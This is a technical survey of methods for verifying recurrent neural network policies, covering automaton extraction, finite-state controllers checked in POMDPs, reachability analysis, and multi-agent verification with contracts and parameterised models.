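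### Counting and the limits of finite automata

An LSTM can count in its cell state. If the forget and input gates equal 1 and the candidate value is 1 or −1, the cell value changes by 1 each step. In 32-bit arithmetic, sigmoid and tanh round to exactly 1 for large inputs, so the counter can stay exact up to about 16.8 million. The toy network counts in a similar way with a ReLU.

A GRU cannot count like this. Its new hidden value is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate value between −1 and 1, so it always stays in that range. A plain RNN with tanh has the same restriction. These networks would have to represent larger counts with ever smaller differences in hidden values, which rounding soon erases.

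The standard example of a language that requires counting is a^n b^n, a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No finite automaton recognises it for every n. An automaton with k states must reach the same state after two different numbers of a's, i and j, between 0 and k, because that range contains k + 1 numbers. It then either accepts both a^i b^i and a^j b^i or rejects both, although only the first is in the language.

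A learned automaton is therefore wrong beyond some length. It might treat five or more a's alike and accept a^6 b^5, or reject every sequence with more than five a's. In the second case, the automaton satisfies the property that no accepted sequence has more than five a's, but the network violates it. If random sequences have equal chances of a and b and an average length of nine, the sequences a^n b^n with n of 6 or more have a total probability of about 0.000009. A test with 20,000 random sequences misses all of them about 84% of the time, and the algorithm then reports "property satisfied". The PAC guarantee for ε = 0.0005 still holds, because violations are rare among random sequences.

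Weiss and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced parentheses nested up to 11 deep. Every proposed automaton was correct up to a fixed depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. After 400 seconds the depth was 8 for both networks, below the training maximum of 11. With random sampling in place of the partition search, the depth was only 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM.

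Real inputs have a maximum length, and a finite automaton can represent any finite set of sequences. The number of states it needs depends on what the network has to store. For a^n b^n with n up to 1,000, about 2,000 states are enough. With two kinds of brackets nested up to 20 deep, the automaton has to store the kind of bracket opened at each level, so it needs about two million states.

The property may also be independent of the exact count. The toy network never accepts a sequence ending in uud, and three states are enough to prove it, although the network can count without limit. Khmelnitsky and colleagues give the example of XML, where opening and closing tags must match. A finite automaton cannot check the matching in full, but it can check that each opening tag has a closing tag of the same name somewhere after it.

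If a finite automaton can express the specification and the network satisfies it, the specification itself is a suitable finite model, because it accepts everything the network accepts and contains no violation. The main obstacle for such properties is therefore proving that the network never accepts a sequence the automaton rejects, rather than finding an automaton that is expressive enough. That proof is the original verification problem, and current learning methods replace it with random tests.

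For properties that do depend on the count, Khmelnitsky and colleagues point to work by Barbot and colleagues on learning context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures of any depth. Mayr and colleagues can also test such properties directly, since their method only needs a yes or no for each sequence. They checked a network that had scored 99.6% on validation data against the grammar for balanced brackets of two kinds. Some runs found a violation, while others ran out of time.

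All these automata also require a finite alphabet, while a speech recogniser or a robot's controller takes real numbers as input. Rounding the inputs to a fixed set of levels soon gives too many symbols for L-star, which needs a transition for every state and symbol. Ten sensor readings with 100 levels each give 10^20 possible inputs per step. Khmelnitsky and colleagues suggest register automata, which can store and compare input values, but leave them to future work.

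## Checking an extracted controller against a model of the environment

For an agent in a known environment, designers can use the network to find a good controller and deploy the extracted controller in its place, so they need to verify only the controller. Carr and colleagues developed this approach for POMDPs.

### Rounding the hidden state

Carr and colleagues get the controller's memory nodes from a quantised bottleneck, a technique that Koul and colleagues introduced in 2019. An encoder compresses the hidden state to B numbers, and the bottleneck rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. With B = 2, for example, encoder values of 0.8 and −0.1 become the code (1, 0). The output layer then maps this code to an action.

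Next, they run the modified network in the POMDP many times and record each code, the action, the observation that followed and the next code. Every code that occurs becomes a memory node. The recorded data fill the table of transitions between nodes, and the output layer gives the action probabilities for each node and observation.

There are at most 3^B codes, which is 9 for B = 2 and 27 for B = 3. The designer chooses B, the width of the bottleneck, so a network with 500 hidden units and B = 3 still has at most 27 codes. Marzari and Marchesini write that this kind of discretisation scales exponentially with the dimension of the hidden state, but that applies only to methods that divide every hidden dimension. The controller keeps only the codes that occur in the recorded runs. The largest controller in the 2020 experiments had 16 nodes.

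### The product Markov chain

Once a controller chooses the actions, only chance decides what happens next in the POMDP. The two together form a Markov chain whose states are pairs (s, n) of an environment state s and a memory node n. If z is the observation in state s, the probability of moving to (s′, n′) is

```
P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σ_a δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a)
```

Here δ gives the controller's action probabilities, η its memory updates, and T the environment's transitions. In Carr and colleagues' version, the memory update can also depend on the action, so η goes inside the sum.

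For example, an agent starts in room A and must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. From A, the action "up" leads to room B, but the door sticks one time in ten and leaves the agent in A. From B, "down" leads to the goal. Going down from A or up from B drops the agent into a pit. Both rooms look the same to the agent.

A controller with two memory nodes can do this. In node 0 it goes up and switches to node 1, where it goes down. The chain has these transitions:

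```
(A, 0) → (B, 1)    1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
(A, 0) → (A, 1)    1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
(B, 1) → goal      1
(A, 1) → pit       1
```

The probability of reaching the goal is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the controller passes.

With a single node, the agent has to act the same way in both rooms. If it goes up with probability p, its chance of success v satisfies

```
v = p · (0.9·(1 − p) + 0.1·v),   so   v = 0.9·p·(1 − p) / (1 − 0.1·p)
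```

The best choice is p ≈ 0.51, which reaches the goal only 24% of the time.

For larger chains, a probabilistic model checker such as Storm solves the same kind of linear equations, with one unknown per pair. The equations have no time horizon, so the result covers runs of any length.

Some requirements, such as "keep visiting both places and never hit an obstacle", need a record of the agent's progress. An automaton can keep that record, and its state becomes a third component of the chain. In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) also trained the network on runs from this larger model. That raised the probability of success from 0.80 to 0.85 on a slippery 4-by-4 grid, but changed the result by at most 0.01 on their navigation grids.

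### Adding memory or retraining

If the controller fails, the model checker's results show which pairs (s, n) have too low a chance of success. Carr and colleagues call these pairs critical. The cause may be that the controller has too few nodes, or that the network never learned what to do there. To decide between the two, they compute the average entropy of the controller's choices at the critical pairs:

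```
H = −Σ_a δ(a | n, z) · log_k δ(a | n, z)      (k = number of actions)
```

H is 0 if the controller always picks the same action and 1 if it picks all actions equally often. Above a threshold of 0.5, they treat the choices as arbitrary and retrain the network. Below it, they increase B by one and extract again. (The outline of the 2020 paper has this rule the wrong way round, but its later sections and the 2021 article agree on the version given here.)

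The rule can call for retraining when the controller actually needs more nodes. In the two-room example, the best single-node controller chooses up and down almost equally often, so H is close to 1 and the rule calls for retraining, but no amount of training helps a controller with one node. The procedure would not get stuck on this example, because even B = 1 allows three codes, but it could get stuck on a harder task that needs more nodes. The 2021 experiments also suggest that having too few nodes can raise entropy, since with enough training data the controllers with more nodes had lower entropy.

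The training data come from a policy that solves the task as if the full state were observable. The network learns to imitate that policy from observations alone. For retraining, new runs start at the critical states. One weakness is that a policy with full observability never needs to gather information. Carr and colleagues acknowledge this, citing RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover can check from a distance whether a rock is worth drilling.

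Finding a controller that meets a given requirement is undecidable for POMDPs in general, so the procedure may end without finding one. If it returns a controller that passes the check, the proof that the controller meets the requirement is sound.

### What the first experiments reached

Carr and colleagues compared their method with two conventional POMDP solvers, PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP. In the maze and grid tasks, the objective is to minimize the expected cost of reaching a goal. In the navigation tasks, it is to maximize the probability of reaching a target without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. The table shows selected results from the 2020 paper, including the better solver's result where at least one of the two finished.

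| Task | States | Memory nodes | Extracted controller | Time | Solver | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(5), cost | 23 | 3 | 13.29 | 160 s | 12.04 | 134 s |
| Maze(10), cost | 38 | 5 | 23.02 | 210 s | out of memory | |
| Grid(5), cost | 25 | 9 | 5.91 | 250 s | 5.42 | 2 s |
| Grid(25), cost | 625 | 16 | 35.32 | 6,514 s | out of memory | |
| Navigation(4), probability | 256 | 8 | 0.92 | 160 s | 0.93 | 1,035 s |
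| Navigation(20), probability | 160,000 | 9 | 0.98 | 8,173 s | out of memory | |

The solvers ran out of memory even on small problems, including one with 38 states, because they compute with beliefs. A belief is a probability distribution over the states the agent might be in, and the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the horizon. Checking a fixed controller avoids this growth because it doesn't use beliefs.

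According to the paper's abstract, the results are within 2% of the optimum. That is about right for the smallest tasks, but the cost is 10% above the solver's on Maze(5) and 9% above it on Grid(5). The optimum for the larger tasks is unknown.

On the 5-by-5 navigation grid, verification took 2.2 of 312 seconds, while training took two thirds of the time. The balance shifts as the environment grows. In 2021, Carr and colleagues reached a 30-by-30 grid, where the controller succeeded with probability 0.97 after 17 hours. At 40 by 40, building and checking the chain exceeded the limit of about 28 hours. (The article's results table lists 4 million states for the 30-by-30 grid, but its formula for the size of the environment gives 810,000.)

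For the largest grids, the network was trained on runs from smaller grids. This does not weaken the proof, because the model checker still examines the controller on the full-size grid.

Adding memory nodes makes the chain larger. On the 10-by-10 grid with a hand-designed memory, the chain had 475,053 states with two nodes and 1,900,197 with eight, but eight nodes performed no better than two. With extracted controllers, performance usually levelled off between six and eight nodes.

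### Lexpop

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train the network by trial and error instead of imitation. Their tool, Lexpop, trains an LSTM with 32 units in a fast simulator of the POMDP. It then records more than a million steps of the trained network's behaviour, extracts a controller from them and checks it with Storm. Both extraction methods treat the network as a black box, using only the recorded observations and actions.

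Alergia, an algorithm for learning automata from examples, arranges the recorded runs in a tree where runs with the same beginning share a branch. It merges two nodes of the tree if a statistical test finds no difference between the actions that follow them. With unlimited data, it finds the right controller whenever the network behaves like a finite controller. The designer can't easily control how many nodes the result has.

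The other method, called SIG, trains a second network to imitate the first. The second network's only memory is a choice of one node from a list of fixed length. Gradient descent cannot work through a sudden jump from one node to another, so during training SIG uses a weighted mixture of nodes:

```
weights = softmax((p + g) / τ)
```

Here p contains a score for each node, g is random noise, and the temperature τ falls during training. If p + g is 2 for one node and 1 for another, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at τ = 0.1. By the end of training, the mixture puts almost all its weight on one node. SIG then feeds every combination of node and observation through the network and copies the results into the controller's tables.

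A SIG memory layer with ten units gives at most ten nodes, while a bottleneck with B = 10 allows 59,049 codes. Hudák and colleagues criticise the older bottleneck technique because the number of possible codes grows exponentially with B and because its memory updates cannot be random.

They compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading POMDP solver, which they gave 30 minutes per task. The values are probabilities of reaching a target for the last three tasks and rewards for the others, and higher is better for all of them. Lexpop's figures are averages over ten training runs, leaving out the best and worst results.

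| Task | States | SAYNT | Network, simulated | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
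| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Lexpop's controllers beat SAYNT's on the five largest tasks. SAYNT is clearly better on rocks-16, where its full knowledge of the model helps.

The SIG controllers have only three memory nodes, against 4 to 20 for Alergia, but they can still be large. The evade task has 158,000 possible observations, so a three-node controller needs a table with up to 474,000 rows. The agent probably gets most of the information it needs for this task from the current observation and very little from its memory.

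Hudák and colleagues say that Lexpop handles larger POMDPs than Carr and colleagues' method, which they could not run. The published sizes don't show this, since Lexpop's 520,000 states are fewer than the 810,000 in Carr and colleagues' 30-by-30 grid. Lexpop does seem much faster. Its training and extraction take about half an hour, compared with 17 hours for that grid, though the tasks and computers differ.

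### Proofs for a set of environments

Designers are often unsure of the exact transition probabilities, so Lexpop can search for one controller that works across a set of POMDPs. These POMDPs share their states, actions and observations but differ in their transitions and rewards. The controller's score is its worst value across the set. For example, the two-room controller has success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 when the door sticks 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so its score across these three POMDPs is 0.7.

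Lexpop trains the network on a few members of the set, extracts a controller, and uses another verification tool, PAYNT, to find the member in which that controller does worst. It adds this member to the ones it trains on and repeats until time runs out. On a drone task, choosing new members at random made training unstable and led to much lower scores.

The next table compares the average worst-case scores with those of RFPG, an earlier method for such sets, after one hour.

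| Task | States | POMDPs in the set | RFPG | Lexpop, Alergia | Lexpop, SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

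RFPG does better on the small tasks and much worse on the large ones. On the drone and moving-obstacle tasks, however, Hudák and colleagues had to limit RFPG to a single memory node because its calculations were too slow. Some of the difference may therefore arise because RFPG's controller had no memory and the others did.

Extraction also loses more value here than for a single POMDP. On avoid-large, the gap between the network and its controller widened as the network improved. To find the cause, Hudák and colleagues trained the same imitating network with a continuous memory, and it matched the original network. The loss therefore comes from limiting the memory to a few nodes.

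### Which object the certificate covers

The proof covers the extracted controller, and Carr and colleagues (2021) state that the guarantee does not carry over directly to the network.

Rounding alone can make the extracted controller meet a requirement that the network violates. Suppose the hidden value in the two-room example is 0.8 after the network's first step, and the output layer then assigns probability 0.95 to going down. The bottleneck rounds 0.8 to 1, and for that value the output layer assigns probability 1 to going down. The controller therefore succeeds with probability 0.9 and meets the requirement, while the network succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and violates it.

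Memory updates can also differ, because Carr and colleagues' table treats all hidden states with the same code alike. Similar average scores don't show that the network and the controller behave the same way. In Lexpop's evade task, the network and the Alergia controller both score 0.85, but they could fail in different situations, and the network's score is only an estimate from simulated runs.

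Deploying the extracted controller instead of the network removes this gap. The method then produces a verified table that a recurrent network helped to find, while the network itself remains unverified. Some value is lost in extraction, such as the drop from 0.61 to 0.58 on the drone task. Like a learned automaton, the controller needs a finite list of possible inputs.

Checking a controller against an environment model does not detect errors in the model itself. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Carr and Topcu co-wrote, notes this limit for formal methods in general. If the door in the two-room example really sticks 30% of the time, the certified controller reaches the goal with probability 0.7, although the proof of 0.9 is correct for the model. Verifying the controller against a set of POMDPs helps if the real environment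 is in the set, but a set with three sticking rates does not cover a door that can lock for good.

### Neural feedback loops

Other work describes the environment with equations. Marzari and Marchesini describe *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, by Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in two ways that don't fit it well. They list it among methods for verifying recurrent policies, and they call it a backward analysis that requires deterministic transitions.

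The controllers in that paper are feed-forward networks, with no hidden state. The environment follows known linear equations, which may change over time:

```
x_(t+1) = A_t·x_t + B_t·u_t + c_t + ω_t
```

Here x is the state and u is the control input. The disturbance ω and the error in each measurement can take any value within known limits, so transitions need not be deterministic. An extension adds polynomial terms in the state. Most of the paper is about computing forward reachable sets over a fixed number of steps, but it also includes a backward analysis.

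The method bounds the controller by linear functions of the measurement and substitutes them into the equations, so the bounds on the control input still depend on the state. Everett and colleagues also split the set of starting states, which gave bounds with a fifth of the excess size of an earlier method's and took 1/150 of the time to compute. They also applied the method to a system with 270 state variables.

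A plain RNN could be put into this form, although Everett and colleagues do not do so. The hidden state would become part of x, and the network would output its next hidden state as an extra control input, which the equations would copy into the next x. The reachable set would have to cover the environment and the hidden state together, and its errors would build up over time, as in other linear-bound methods. An LSTM would also need bounds for the products in its gates.

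## Why many agents and rich observations defeat explicit models

Hudák and colleagues verified controllers for a single agent with a finite list of possible observations. Adding a second agent multiplies the number of states, and adding a camera makes the list of possible observations too long to write down. A method that helps with one of these problems often doesn't help with the other.

### Joint states

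If an environment has s states and each of n agents has k memory nodes, the whole system has up to

```
s × k^n
```

joint states. With 1,000 environment states and 8 memory nodes per agent, that is 8,000 for one agent, 4.1 million for four and 2.1 billion for seven.

Usually s grows too, because the environment's state includes every agent's position. On a 10-by-10 grid, an agent with 8 memory nodes can be in any of 800 combinations of cell and node, so n such agents have 800^n joint states. Two agents have 640,000 and four have about 4.1 × 10^11. For comparison, Carr and colleagues' single-agent method ran out of time at about 2.56 million environment states. Each joint state can also have many successors. If each of four agents chooses randomly among five actions, there are 5^4 = 625 joint actions.

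Many joint states are unreachable, and a model checker can skip those. If the n agents are identical, it can also merge states that differ only by swapping agents. But merging reduces the number of states by at most a factor of n!, which is 24 for four agents.

### On/off choices in the solver

The exact MILP encoding describes joint states with constraints instead of listing them, so its size grows only in proportion to the number of agents. However, the number of cases the solver may have to search still grows exponentially. Four agents with 16 ReLUs each, over nine steps, have up to 4 × 16 × 9 = 576 on/off choices in their networks alone, which allow 2^576 patterns, or about 2.5 × 10^173. Selecting each agent's highest-scoring action adds more cases.

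A count of 576 may be manageable, since Hosseini and colleagues solved Lunar Lander queries with 640 recurrent ReLUs. But interval bounds settled some of those ReLUs in advance. They will probably settle fewer with several agents, because each agent observes the others, so its input includes the uncertainty about all their positions.

### Observations

If an observation has d features with r levels each, a table with an entry for every observation has up to r^d entries. An 8-by-8 image with black-or-white pixels has 2^64 possible values, about 1.8 × 10^19. A 28-by-28 image with 256 shades of grey, the size of an MNIST digit, has about 10^1888.

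More agents mean more to observe. If a drone receives one of 128 message codes from each of six neighbours, the messages alone have 128^6 possible combinations, about 4.4 trillion.

Most of these observations never occur. A finite POMDP in which each state produces one fixed observation cannot have more observations than states. This limit doesn't apply to a real camera, because it hardly ever returns the same image twice, even from the same spot, due to sensor noise and changing light.

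Methods that use equations don't need a table, so a large number of features is less of a problem for them. What they need is a formula for the observation in each state. For a very simple camera there is one. Suppose a single row of eight pixels sees a lamp at position p. The brightness of pixel 3 could then be

```
ReLU(p − 2) − 2·ReLU(p − 3) + ReLU(p − 4)
```

which is 1 at p = 3 and falls to 0 at p = 2 and p = 4. No one can write such a formula for a street with shadows, rain and parked cars.

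Bounding every pixel separately doesn't help much either. As the lamp moves along the row, each pixel is sometimes bright and sometimes dark, so its interval must include both values. Only eight real images have the lamp exactly on a pixel, but independent intervals allow all 256 bright-or-dark combinations, including images with no lamp or eight lamps. The policy may well do something dangerous on one of these impossible images. The certificates for MNIST digits avoid this difficulty because an open-loop query doesn't depend on which image comes next.

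### Simple Spread

The most direct evidence on systems with several recurrent agents comes from Simple Spread, a task in which n agents must cover n landmarks without colliding. Hosseini and colleagues tested it with two and four agents, each controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 8 units. The agents start anywhere in a square with sides of length 2, and at each step they move in one of four directions or do nothing.

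Each agent observes the horizontal and vertical positions of all agents and landmarks, which is 4n numbers for n agents (8 for two agents, 16 for four). Half of these numbers are constant in this experiment because the landmarks stay in the same places.

Both requirements concern only the first agent. One requires it to keep returning to a landmark, and the other requires it to reach a landmark and stay there, where "at a landmark" means within 0.1. Neither addresses collisions or the landmarks that the other agents should cover. Each requirement nests two temporal operators with the same limit t, which ranges from 0 to 9. When t is 9, the formula depends on positions up to step 18, which doubles the number of on/off choices to 1,152.

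The exact encoding resolved every query. Hosseini and colleagues plot the running times on a logarithmic scale and describe their growth as almost exponential in the number of steps.

The reported answers are less credible than the timings because two of them contradict each other when t is 1 or more. According to the paper, the first agent satisfies "reaches a landmark within t steps and stays there for t steps" but violates "at each of the next t steps, a visit to a landmark is at most t steps away". An agent that meets the first requirement must be at a landmark at step t, and that visit is at most t steps away from every step the second requirement covers, so the agent meets the second requirement too. The paper's prose describes the two requirements in the opposite order from its formulas, so someone may have swapped the labels.

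Marzari and Marchesini write that existing methods for recurrent policies "fail to scale to multiple agents or high-dimensional spaces". For this claim they cite two reinforcement-learning benchmarks for power grids, not verification studies, and they don't cite Hosseini and colleagues. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) also omits Hosseini and colleagues' work from its table of tools. The table lists recurrent networks for only two entries, alpha-beta-CROWN and the controller extraction by Carr and colleagues. It classifies the controller extraction as a check of single decisions, although that method's model checking covers runs of any length.

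Exact verification of several recurrent agents has therefore been done, for up to four agents with 16 recurrent units each, over short horizons and in an environment with piecewise-linear equations, though "fail to scale" is a fair description of the running times. The claim about high-dimensional spaces is easier to defend, since 16 numbers are far fewer than a camera image contains.

### Checking agents one at a time

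The remedy that takes the least computation is to analyze each agent separately. Marzari and Marchesini do this for cooperative teams of recurrent agents. Because each agent acts on its own observation and hidden state, they estimate a violation rate for each one and report the highest. Computation grows linearly with the number of agents. They tested the method on a box-pushing task, using GRUs with 16 and 32 units.

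This works only for requirements that split in the same way, such as "Both agents push when they stand in front of the box". It doesn't work for "No two agents enter the same cell", because two moves that are harmless on their own can together violate it.

The highest individual failure rate also understates how often the team fails, because by the paper's own definition the team fails if at least one agent does. If 20 agents each fail independently 1% of the time, the highest individual rate is 1%, but at least one agent fails about 18% of the time.

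Checking agents separately also ignores which hidden states can occur together. Suppose two robots take turns at a narrow door, and each goes first if it remembers having waited last time. Either robot can remember having waited, but they can't both remember it at once. A verifier that freely combines their feasible hidden states would include that case and report a collision that can't happen. The state (6, 0) in the toy network is the same kind of error, except that here the impossible pair is two agents' memories.

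### Adding up pairs

Collisions always involve two agents, so a verifier can add up the collision probabilities for each pair to get an upper bound on the probability of any collision. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies this method to five to seven drones that search for targets on a 20-by-20 grid and send each other message codes. Seven drones have 400^7 joint positions, about 1.6 × 10^18, while each of the 21 pairs has 160,000.

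One approach trains a decision tree to imitate each drone's network, then translates the trees into a Markov chain for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. For seven drones, adding the collision probabilities for each pair gave 0.41%, compared with 0.38% in simulation. For three drones, PRISM could still check the joint model directly, which gave 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from adding the pairs.

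The sum has one term per pair, so it grows with the square of the number of drones. Ten drones have 45 pairs. At 0.03% per pair, the bound is 1.35%, which exceeds the 1% limit even though each pair alone is well below it.

These figures are estimates, not proofs, for two reasons. First, the trees choose the same action as the networks only 97.9% of the time, so over a 200-step run with seven drones they would disagree about 29 times. Second, the behaviour of the drones outside each pair comes from 1,000 recorded runs, sorted into 48 typical situations.

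Farooq and Iqbal put the resulting error at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points over 21 pairs, and conclude that the total stays well below 1%. But their own figures add up to 2.09% (0.41 + 1.68). The close match with simulation suggests that the real error is much smaller, but it was observed only in these runs and does not establish a bound.

The drones' networks choose each action from the current observation and messages, so they have no hidden state. The trees imitated networks with a fixed list of message codes about 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than networks that send continuous values, and verification was three to four times as fast. This advantage would probably carry over to recurrent agents.

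### Contracts

An assume-guarantee contract states what an agent may assume and what it must guarantee in return. If every agent keeps its contract whenever the others keep theirs, and the contracts together imply the requirement, the verifier can prove the requirement without building the joint model.

Two copies of the toy network, A and B, share an environment. When A's output is above 6 and B's is at most 9, A's next input is negative. The same rule applies to B with the roles reversed. In all other cases, the input can be anything between −3 and 3. A's contract is that its output stays at or below 9 as long as B's has done so, and B's contract mirrors it.

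Checking A alone is easy, because the set from 0 to 9 is an invariant if the verifier assumes that B's output is at most 9. The same goes for B. The argument isn't circular. Both outputs start at 0, so if either ever exceeded 9, there would be a first step at which it did. Both contracts' assumptions held up to the step before, so neither output could have exceeded 9 at that step.

In a one-step check of four agents with 16 ReLUs each, the verifier faces up to 2^64 on/off patterns if it checks the agents together, but at most 4 × 2^16 = 262,144 if it checks them separately. The hard part is then finding contracts that are strong enough for the other agents to rely on and weak enough for each agent to satisfy, much like finding invariants for a single network.

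Using such contracts for learned agents is still mostly a plan. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) mentions several uses in multi-agent systems, but none in policy learning or verification at the scale practical robots need.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) has since brought contracts into training. In its main example, a rook, a king and a knight press coloured plates to open gates until the king can reach a throne. Each contract covers one or more events, such as pressing the blue plate, and sets a time limit and a minimum probability of success for each event. That probability must hold from every state in which that part of the task can begin. An algorithm assigns the events to agents and reassigns them if an agent performs them poorly.

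Agents that meet their own contracts provably also meet the combined contract. On the path the team finally chose, the estimated success rates for the six events were 0.99, 1.00, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. If these rates were guaranteed, the team would succeed with a probability of at least 0.96, the product of the six.

The estimates aren't guaranteed, as Klukas and Neary say. They come from simulated runs, while the contract concerns the worst starting state. A policy that always succeeds from 99 starting cells and always fails from the hundredth has an average success rate of 0.99 but a guaranteed rate of 0.

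The agents also hardly interact. Only one event is in progress at a time, and the theory assumes that idle agents don't interfere. In the maze, agents can share a cell, so they cannot collide. The policies are lookup tables, not neural networks. On three other tasks, the trained teams succeeded in every final test, and comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. These results concern training and provide little evidence about whether contracts would make recurrent agents easier to verify.

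### Any number of identical agents

A swarm may gain or lose members while it runs, so a proof for exactly four agents isn't enough. Parameterised verification checks whether a property holds for every number of agents. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) notes that this problem is undecidable in general, but gives a restricted class of systems and properties for which checking one small instance determines whether the property holds for all larger ones.

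*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the idea to agents with neural networks. Its example is a colony that needs a guard. Each agent starts with 3 health points, can have at most 4, and dies at 0. Guarding costs 2 points and resting restores 1, but if nobody guards, every agent loses 3. A small network determines from an agent's health whether the agent volunteers to guard.

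The method models a few agents individually and merges all the others into one abstract agent. This abstract agent records which states occur among the others, but not how many agents are in each state. With five health values, there are 31 possible sets of states, however large the colony. Omitting the counts loses nothing relevant, because an agent's health depends only on its own action and on whether anyone guarded.

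One question was whether two agents can both survive for k steps. In a colony of two, each can guard once, which leaves both with 2 points after two steps. In the third step, a guard would die, and without a guard both agents would die. Three agents can take turns forever if the network makes them volunteer at the right moments. The solver confirmed this pattern up to five steps, finding that two agents are enough for two steps and that three are necessary and sufficient for three to five.

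The table shows the solving times in seconds for colonies of a fixed size, with a limit of one hour.

| Agents | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.46 | 5.49 | 61.47 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 133.28 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 3.41 | 17.74 | 95.83 |
| 6 | 5.09 | 17.58 | timeout | timeout |

At five steps, the queries for two and three agents took 195 seconds in total, and their results also determine the answer for every larger colony. The single query for six agents did not finish in an hour.

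Verification with the abstract agent takes a lot of computation, though. The other question was whether the agents survive whatever they choose to do. Survival is not guaranteed for even one step, since every agent may choose to rest. Dead agents stay dead, so survival is not guaranteed for any longer period either, yet the solver timed out at three and at six steps.

These results cover only tiny feed-forward networks, with two layers of 4 ReLUs and a single input. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020), the source of the MILP-based tool used to solve them, also assumes feed-forward perception and a fixed number of agents. With recurrent agents, each agent's state would include its hidden state, so agents with different histories would have different states. The record of which states occur could then grow at every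 step instead of staying at five entries.

The method also requires the agents to be identical and unable to see how many others took a given action, so it cannot handle a rule such as "push only if two others are pushing."

### Replacing the camera

To model a camera, a designer can train a generative network that takes the state of the world, plus a few random numbers for things like light and texture, and outputs an image. Connecting this generator to the policy produces a single network from state to action, with the pixels as an internal layer. If the generator consists of ReLU layers, it fits directly into the exact encoding.

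A generator also makes the problem larger. One with 256 ReLUs, which would be small for images, adds 4 × 9 × 256 = 9,216 on/off choices for four agents over nine steps, 16 times as many as the agents' own networks have.

The proof then covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may differ from those that the camera will deliver. The pendulum experiment likewise replaced the sine in the equations with a network, but the resulting error is much harder to measure for images. Recurrent agents add a difficulty because they compare images over time. If the generator's random numbers may change freely at every step, the proof has to cover unrealistic sequences, such as a street that jumps from noon to midnight between two frames. If the numbers stay fixed, the proof leaves out realistic changes, such as a cloud passing in front of the sun.

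A coarser replacement drops the image altogether and models the perception network as a table of probabilities. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) cites work by Calinescu and colleagues that builds such a table with the help of robustness verifiers. For a pedestrian detector, the table might give a 1% chance of reporting "clear" when someone is in the road. The agent then has only two observations, so the methods for POMDPs apply again, including the extraction of controllers from recurrent networks.

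A model that treats each frame separately omits the correlation between misses in consecutive frames. A dark coat at night is just as dark in the next frame, so a detector that misses a person in 1% of single frames could miss the same person in three consecutive frames close to 1% of the time. If the misses were independent, the probability would be one in a million.

### Neuro-symbolic games

In the approaches so far, the other agents follow known policies, but a pedestrian doesn't. Stochastic games cover this case. In these games, several agents choose actions at the same time, chance influences the next state, and the solver searches for the best strategy against whatever an opponent might do.

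*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) adds neural perception to concurrent stochastic games with two agents, and *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* defines the resulting games for any fixed number of agents. The environment's state is continuous, but each agent has finitely many states and uses a neural network to sort its observations into finitely many classes, such as "near" and "far". According to the overview *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), the intended applications include autonomous driving and aircraft controllers.

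The perception network takes the state as input, not an image of it, so the model leaves out the camera. This makes the continuous state space manageable. For a ReLU classifier, the states that lead to the same class form finitely many regions with flat sides, and a solver can work with those regions instead of single points.

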